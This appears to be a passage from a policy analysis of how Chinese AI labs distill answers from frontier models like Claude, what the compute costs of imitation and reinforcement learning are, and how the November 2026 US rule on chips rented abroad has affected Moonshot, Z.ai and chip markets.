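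These three comparisons use different measures (pretraining compute, tokens and parameters), so they don't give a precise figure for the saving. "Several-fold" is still a reasonable guess, at least for abilities that the teacher can demonstrate in writing. In the lag model above, a threefold saving shortens a 14-month lag to 7 months, so a saving of even roughly this size would matter a great deal.

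Some researchers think the effect is smaller for the leading Chinese labs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that data from frontier models gives a student model a very good start in reasoning, especially if developers add it before post-training, but argues that this is far from the main reason for Chinese labs' progress and that losing it wouldn't slow them much. Both views could be right, because distillation may let a weak lab do what would otherwise take several times its compute, while a lab that already has a strong reasoning model can generate much of the same material itself.

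### The cost of collecting and imitating answers

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. It multiplied 10 million exchanges by 10,000 tokens each, following a suggestion by Nathan Lambert, who thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Judging by the US agencies' figures, the true amount may be much smaller, at about a thousand tokens per exchange. A high estimate is useful for testing Anthropic's claim because if a campaign of 100 billion tokens needs few chips, a smaller one needs even fewer.

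Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if Claude had 200 billion active parameters, writing 100 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP on chips belonging to Anthropic or its cloud suppliers. The Chinese lab needs only ordinary computers to send the questions and save the answers, which would take up around 400 gigabytes and fit on a laptop.

The lab does need money if it pays the normal price. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the price of Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If all 100 billion tokens were output, they would cost $2.5 million. If four fifths were input, as can happen when an agent sends its whole history with every request, the total would be $900,000. Newer models may have different prices. A lab that used fraudulent accounts may have paid less. Anthropic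 says distillers most often exploited accounts for education, security research and startups, and such programs often offer discounts or free credits.

The lab then has to train its own model on the answers. For a student with 37 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V3, the calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

At 40 percent of peak speed, this takes about 15,600 H100-hours and costs about $31,000 at $2 per hour. That is less than 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3. A Chinese company can still rent 760 H100s at one site without triggering the November rule, and those could finish in under a day. A thousand H20s would need four to five days.

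The assumed 40 percent of peak speed is too optimistic. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured every stage of Olmo 3's training. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of reasoning examples took about 9,000 H100-hours, which is only 13 percent of peak speed. (The formula ignores some of the extra work that long texts require, so the true figure is somewhat higher.) At the same rate, the 100-billion-token example would take 47,000 H100-hours. Three passes through the data, which DeepSeek sometimes made, would take about 140,000, and the 760 H100s would need eight days instead of one.

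Memory sets a minimum number of chips, no matter how much time the lab has. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store the adjustments as well as the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so training a model of that size would need nearly 11 terabytes, or at least 134 H100s. The chips also need fast links between them. A lab therefore needs some advanced chips to train a large student, but hundreds are enough.

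### Reinforcement learning with a teacher's help

Imitation is usually only the first step of post-training. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on its distilled models but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. A model trained only to copy solutions gets no feedback on the mistakes it tends to make.

RL takes far more chip time per token than imitation. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3's RL took about 96,000 H100-hours, although the model was trained on only 19 billion tokens of its own attempts. That is nearly 13 times as much chip time per token as imitation took. Most of the time went into generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The chips that adjusted the model's parameters spent about three quarters of their time waiting for new attempts.

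At that rate, a student with 37 billion active parameters would need about 590,000 H100-hours to learn from 100 billion tokens of its own attempts. DeepSeek was probably more efficient. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained by RL alone, made 5.3 million attempts in 101,000 H800-hours. If the attempts averaged 6,000 tokens, which is a guess, 100 billion tokens would have taken about 320,000 H800-hours. No Chinese lab has published how much computing it used for RL on a 2026 model, but training agents on long programming tasks has probably increased the amount RL needs since then.

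Counting only the final run also leaves out the experiments before it. For Olmo 3, all the imitation runs together took 14 times as long as the final ones. The factor was 12 for RL and only about 3 for pretraining. The table applies these factors to the example.

| Stage | Final run, H100-hours | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 100 billion tokens | None | None |
| Training on those tokens once | 47,000 | 660,000 |
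| RL on 100 billion tokens of the student's own attempts | 590,000 | 7.3 million |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million (on H800s) | 8.8 million |

The figures that include experiments are probably too high for imitation and RL, since a lab can test its methods on a small part of the data, but they still show how much the stages differ. Imitation with all its experiments would occupy about 300 H100s for three months, and heavy RL would occupy about 3,400 for the same period. Heavy RL could take nearly as many chips as developing the base model.

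A teacher can help with RL without much reducing the computing RL needs. Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 of its exchanges with Claude for grading, they would have covered less than 3 percent of the attempts in a run like R1-Zero's. But DeepSeek could have used them to train its own grader. It trained the model that judged the helpfulness of R1's answers on just 66,000 pairs of answers. A good grader lets a lab extend RL to writing and other work that no simple program can check, though the lab still has to generate every attempt on its own chips.

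Using the teacher as a source of tasks could increase the compute a lab uses. Anthropic says some campaigns aimed to produce tens of thousands of tasks for RL. If a lab collected 50,000 tasks and its model made 16 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate 8 billion tokens. At Olmo 3's rate, this would take about 47,000 H100-hours, the same compute as training on 100 billion tokens of saved answers. The tasks might total only a few hundred million tokens, so a campaign that looks small in Anthropic's records can lead to a large training run.

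### The base model and serving

Every student model in these experiments started from an already pretrained base model. Pretraining Olmo 3's largest model took 1.05 million H100-hours, more than a hundred times as many as one imitation run. A small developer can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight base model, as the Shanghai researchers did when they trained Qwen2.5-72B on o1's answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek can't do the same if they want to release something better than the best open model, so they need computing for pretraining as well as for any distillation.

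Distillation can also reduce the number of chips needed to serve the finished model, though it still needs some. A 32-billion-parameter student does slightly less arithmetic per token than R1 and needs about a twentieth of the memory for its parameters. For a company short of chips, that may matter more than the saving in training, though the company would have to accept a weaker model. Once the model had processed 300 billion tokens for users, serving would have taken more compute in total than imitation.

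### Does extraction require advanced chips?

Anthropic's claim is wrong if "extraction" means collecting answers, which takes no AI chips on the Chinese side. The claim is only slightly more accurate if "extraction" includes training on the answers, because that takes hundreds of good chips and every major Chinese developer has them. Training on another 100 billion tokens would take about 47,000 H100-hours, worth less than $100,000, while the answers themselves would cost up to $2.5 million. A lab would probably run out of money, accounts or useful questions before it ran out of chips.

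The claim is much stronger if it refers to everything a lab must do to turn the answers into a model near the frontier. That takes a strong base model, a lot of RL and many experiments, which together need thousands of chips for months. A lab with fewer chips will get less from the same data. This probably helps explain why MiniMax, which collected far more from Claude than Moonshot did, hasn't produced a better model, though differences in talent could also explain it.

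But chip limits would restrict base models and RL even if nobody used distillation. They reduce what a lab can gain from extracted answers but do little to reduce how many it can collect. They also make the answers more attractive. At $2 per hour, $2.5 million would rent 1.25 million H100-hours, nearly half of what V3's training took. A lab that can easily get chips might prefer to spend the money that way, while one that can't may find it easier to buy answers already computed on American chips.

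Chip limits have a more direct effect when the teacher is an open-weight model, because the lab has to run the teacher on its own or rented chips. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that these models are now strong enough to replace Claude and GPT as teachers. Using one also avoids legal trouble. The Olmo team used 4.9 million AMD processor-hours to generate and filter training data. Each processor has about a fifth of an H100's peak speed, so this was very roughly equal to 900,000 H100-hours, almost as much as pretraining the largest model took, though Morrison and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of hours directly. When a lab extracts its data from Claude, Anthropic supplies the computing for that part of the work.

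The type of chip matters as well as the number. Running a teacher model and generating RL attempts both depend mainly on memory speed, so China's stock of H20s is better suited to this work than the half of Huawei's 2026 output that uses slower memory. Controls on high-bandwidth memory are therefore likely to limit Chinese labs' gains from distillation more than controls on arithmetic speed do.

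## What happened when access was cut, and what Chinese developers say

The US rule on chips rented abroad took effect on November 19, 2026. It is closer to a natural experiment than earlier rules were, because it threatened computing power that Chinese labs were already using. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing for some people or companies but not others, and researchers compare the two groups. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also been making their models harder to distill, so two things changed at about the same time. Most of what is known about the effects comes from unnamed people who spoke within days of the rule.

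### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On November 26, Reuters reported that US chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) adds that this would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027.

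| Company | What had already happened | What the sources expected |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November target, partly because of safeguards against distillation | The chip rule could delay the model to early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Safeguards against distillation slowed its work | Twelve months or more between major releases if it loses all overseas computing |

The sources blamed the safeguards for delays that had already happened, while the chip rule's effects were still forecasts. Two people confirmed that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one of them blamed the safeguards, and only in part.

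The dates also make it unlikely that the rule caused the missed target. The rule took effect eleven days before the end of November and gave existing data centers until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Z.ai hoped to finish training by the end of the year, well before that deadline. The rule could still delay GLM-5.5 if data centers drop Chinese customers early, or if Z.ai was counting on chips that hadn't arrived.

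Moonshot's forecast gives a rough idea of how much it depends on chips abroad. If only computing power limits how fast it can finish a model, taking twice as long means losing half of that power. If two of the usual six months go to work that more chips can't speed up, the other four would have to stretch to ten, which implies a loss of 60 percent. Moonshot therefore seems to get at least half of its computing power abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by The Information that fits this estimate, saying that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. That claim also comes from insiders, but it makes Moonshot less likely to have trained K3 mainly on H20s in China.

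But the six-month figure is questionable. K3 came out a year after K2, with several improved versions of K2 in between. If K4 arrives in mid-2027, it will have taken about as long as K3 did.

Both companies were also attempting much larger models, which could explain some of the delay. In July, Moonshot was already planning to make K4 significantly larger than K3 and looking for more Blackwell chips, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. If K4 has twice as many active parameters as K3 and trains on 1.5 times as many tokens, for example, it will need three times as much pretraining compute. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the base model of GLM-5.4.

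Z.ai released GLM-5.4 while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished. The company says that GLM-5.4's design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, though it has only 750 billion. Even if that claim is too generous, GLM-5.4 needs about a quarter of the memory for its parameters that a 3-trillion-parameter model would. Building on an existing model presumably also spared Z.ai most of the pretraining. A lab can therefore keep releasing competitive models for some time while a shortage delays its next large one.

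### What the safeguards reveal about distillation

If the safeguards slowed these labs, chips weren't the main limit on how much they could distill. A lab without enough chips to train on the answers it already had would lose little by losing access to more. This agrees with the experiments showing that imitation takes far less computing than pretraining or reinforcement learning. It also counts against the view that leading Chinese labs would hardly notice the loss of American data, though "slowed" could mean anything from a few weeks to several months.

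Constantin reports that in September Anthropic linked Moonshot to more than 23 million exchanges with Claude, compared with 3.4 million in February. The two counts may cover different periods, but they suggest that Anthropic's earlier measures hadn't stopped Moonshot from collecting data.

Moonshot has since begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive substitutes. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic protect their own models, Chinese labs can keep distilling by switching to the best model that is still easy to copy. Moonshot, Google and Meta didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

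Insiders have little to gain by admitting that their company depends on American models, which makes this part of the account more believable. But a manager whose model is late might find it easier to blame Anthropic or Washington than to blame a failed training run.

### How suppliers and prices reacted

Suppliers went further than the rule required. A data center can still rent about 330 B200s to Chinese companies without a license, but sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly told some cloud companies they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers (Stan, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, 2026, citing CNBC). Nvidia's own earlier limit had applied only to customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

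Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't ship servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes investors and lenders there reassessing the risks.

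SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business as delayed or canceled, the largest figure so far for the rule's effect. That total doesn't separate canceled contracts from delayed ones, some of which may resume if the data centers get licenses.

Some data centers are looking for American customers instead. Ronit Jain, who runs the New York startup Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian companies that had served Tencent and other Chinese firms had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". He didn't name the companies, and his startup is building an exchange for AI computing, so it benefits when sellers need new buyers.

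Liquid Compute's index shows what it cost to rent one of Nvidia's B300 chips, as Stan reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026):

| Date | Price per hour |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.55 |
| End of October 2026 | $7.72 |
| November 24, 2026 | $7.19 |

The price fell by 7 percent in less than a month but was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. New orders of B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, so there is no general glut.

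Chinese labs may have lost a lot despite such a small fall. They rent perhaps a tenth of the world's available chips, and other customers can take over much of that capacity. If American companies do so, the rule will widen the gap in computing power by both reducing China's supply and increasing America's.

Prices inside China are a better measure of the shortage there. Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's gray market in late November. That is about eight to ten times the average declared value of the AI servers that apparently reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026, a much larger markup than is usual for smuggled chips. The comparison is rough, because $3.4 million is the top of the range and importers may understate the value of their shipments. Without a series of earlier prices, it is also impossible to tell how much of the markup came from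 the new rule.

### Where the labs can go instead

Moonshot is trying harder to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It had mainly wanted European capacity for serving users but had also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The rule also covers Europe, so large clusters there would need a license, but smaller ones would not, and serving is easy to split among them. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and serve users from abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

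Training in China would require chips that are already there. Bloomberg reported in November that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips in China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips. Pretraining K3 in 90 days would take roughly eight times as many, if a B300 is about as fast as a B200 for this work.

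The effect on China as a whole could be much smaller than on Moonshot. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips abroad make up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. In the simple lag model, losing 23 percent of its compute would set a developer back by less than two months, and losing 32 percent by a little over two. The losses will fall mostly on companies that rent heavily, such as Moonshot, but they include some of China's best developers.

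Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai may eventually help separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the safeguards against distillation. Both companies face the same safeguards, but Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls further behind its schedule than Z.ai does, the chip rule is the more likely cause. With only two companies, one bad training run could distort the comparison. The chip rule may also change. Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks before the trade truce between Washington and Beijing ends on January 10.

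### What developers say about their shortage

Chinese developers were complaining about chips long before the November rule. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek released V3 five months later. By then it had evidently closed much of the gap in methods, still without unrestricted access to chips.

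DeepSeek's technical reports are more specific about the effects of the shortage. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP. According to Kumar and Sahu's *From Chips to LLMs*, DeepSeek also acknowledged that V4 trailed closed models in broad knowledge. These admissions are credible because broad knowledge depends heavily on pretraining and is hard to gain through distillation or better reasoning. They don't show how much more compute DeepSeek would have bought without the controls.

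Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, described a different problem at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that OpenAI put a massive amount of compute into research on its next generation of models, while his own team was stretched thin and used most of its compute to meet customer demand. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at below 20 percent.

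Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, said at the same conference that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening", in the translation Epoch AI quotes. The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown in late 2025, which supported Tang's view, but it shrank again in the following months.

Tang's pessimism has some credibility because Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same month, when a founder would normally want to sound confident. But developers who complain about a shortage may hope to persuade Beijing to subsidize computing power or let in more Nvidia chips.

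Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions days after it launched K3 because demand was too high, according to *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success* (Hsiao, 2026). A company's actions are often better evidence than its statements, and a company doesn't turn away paying customers to make a political point. Sudden success could overwhelm a startup in any country, but Moonshot couldn't legally buy the best chips to expand.

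### Those who say they can manage

Other Chinese executives have played down the shortage. In May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Those chips came from a stockpile Tencent had bought earlier, but the company later rented 15,000 B200s in Japan. In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that China needn't worry about chips, because it could make up for weaker ones, such as those Huawei sells, by linking many of them together.

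Z.ai has gone further than most developers in using Chinese hardware. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. But GLM-Image is a tiny fraction of the size of GLM-5.5. If a rule about American chips could delay GLM-5.5 by months, Z.ai can't yet replace those chips with Chinese ones.

DeepSeek's V4 is the best evidence that a leading Chinese model can run without American chips. Kumar and Sahu report that eight Chinese chipmakers had it working on their hardware the day it came out. They also cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascend 910Cs, so the move they describe to "a fully domestic Chinese stack" applies at most to running the model.

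Chinese chips could probably train a model like K3, but it would take more of them. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a competing chip from Cambricon perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100. The pretraining run that would take 4,900 H100s for 90 days would therefore take roughly 11,000 to 20,000 of the Chinese chips for the same period, even if they lost no more time to faults and communication than H100s do. Huawei expected to make more chips than that in 2026, but every large Chinese developer wants them, for other work as well as pretraining.
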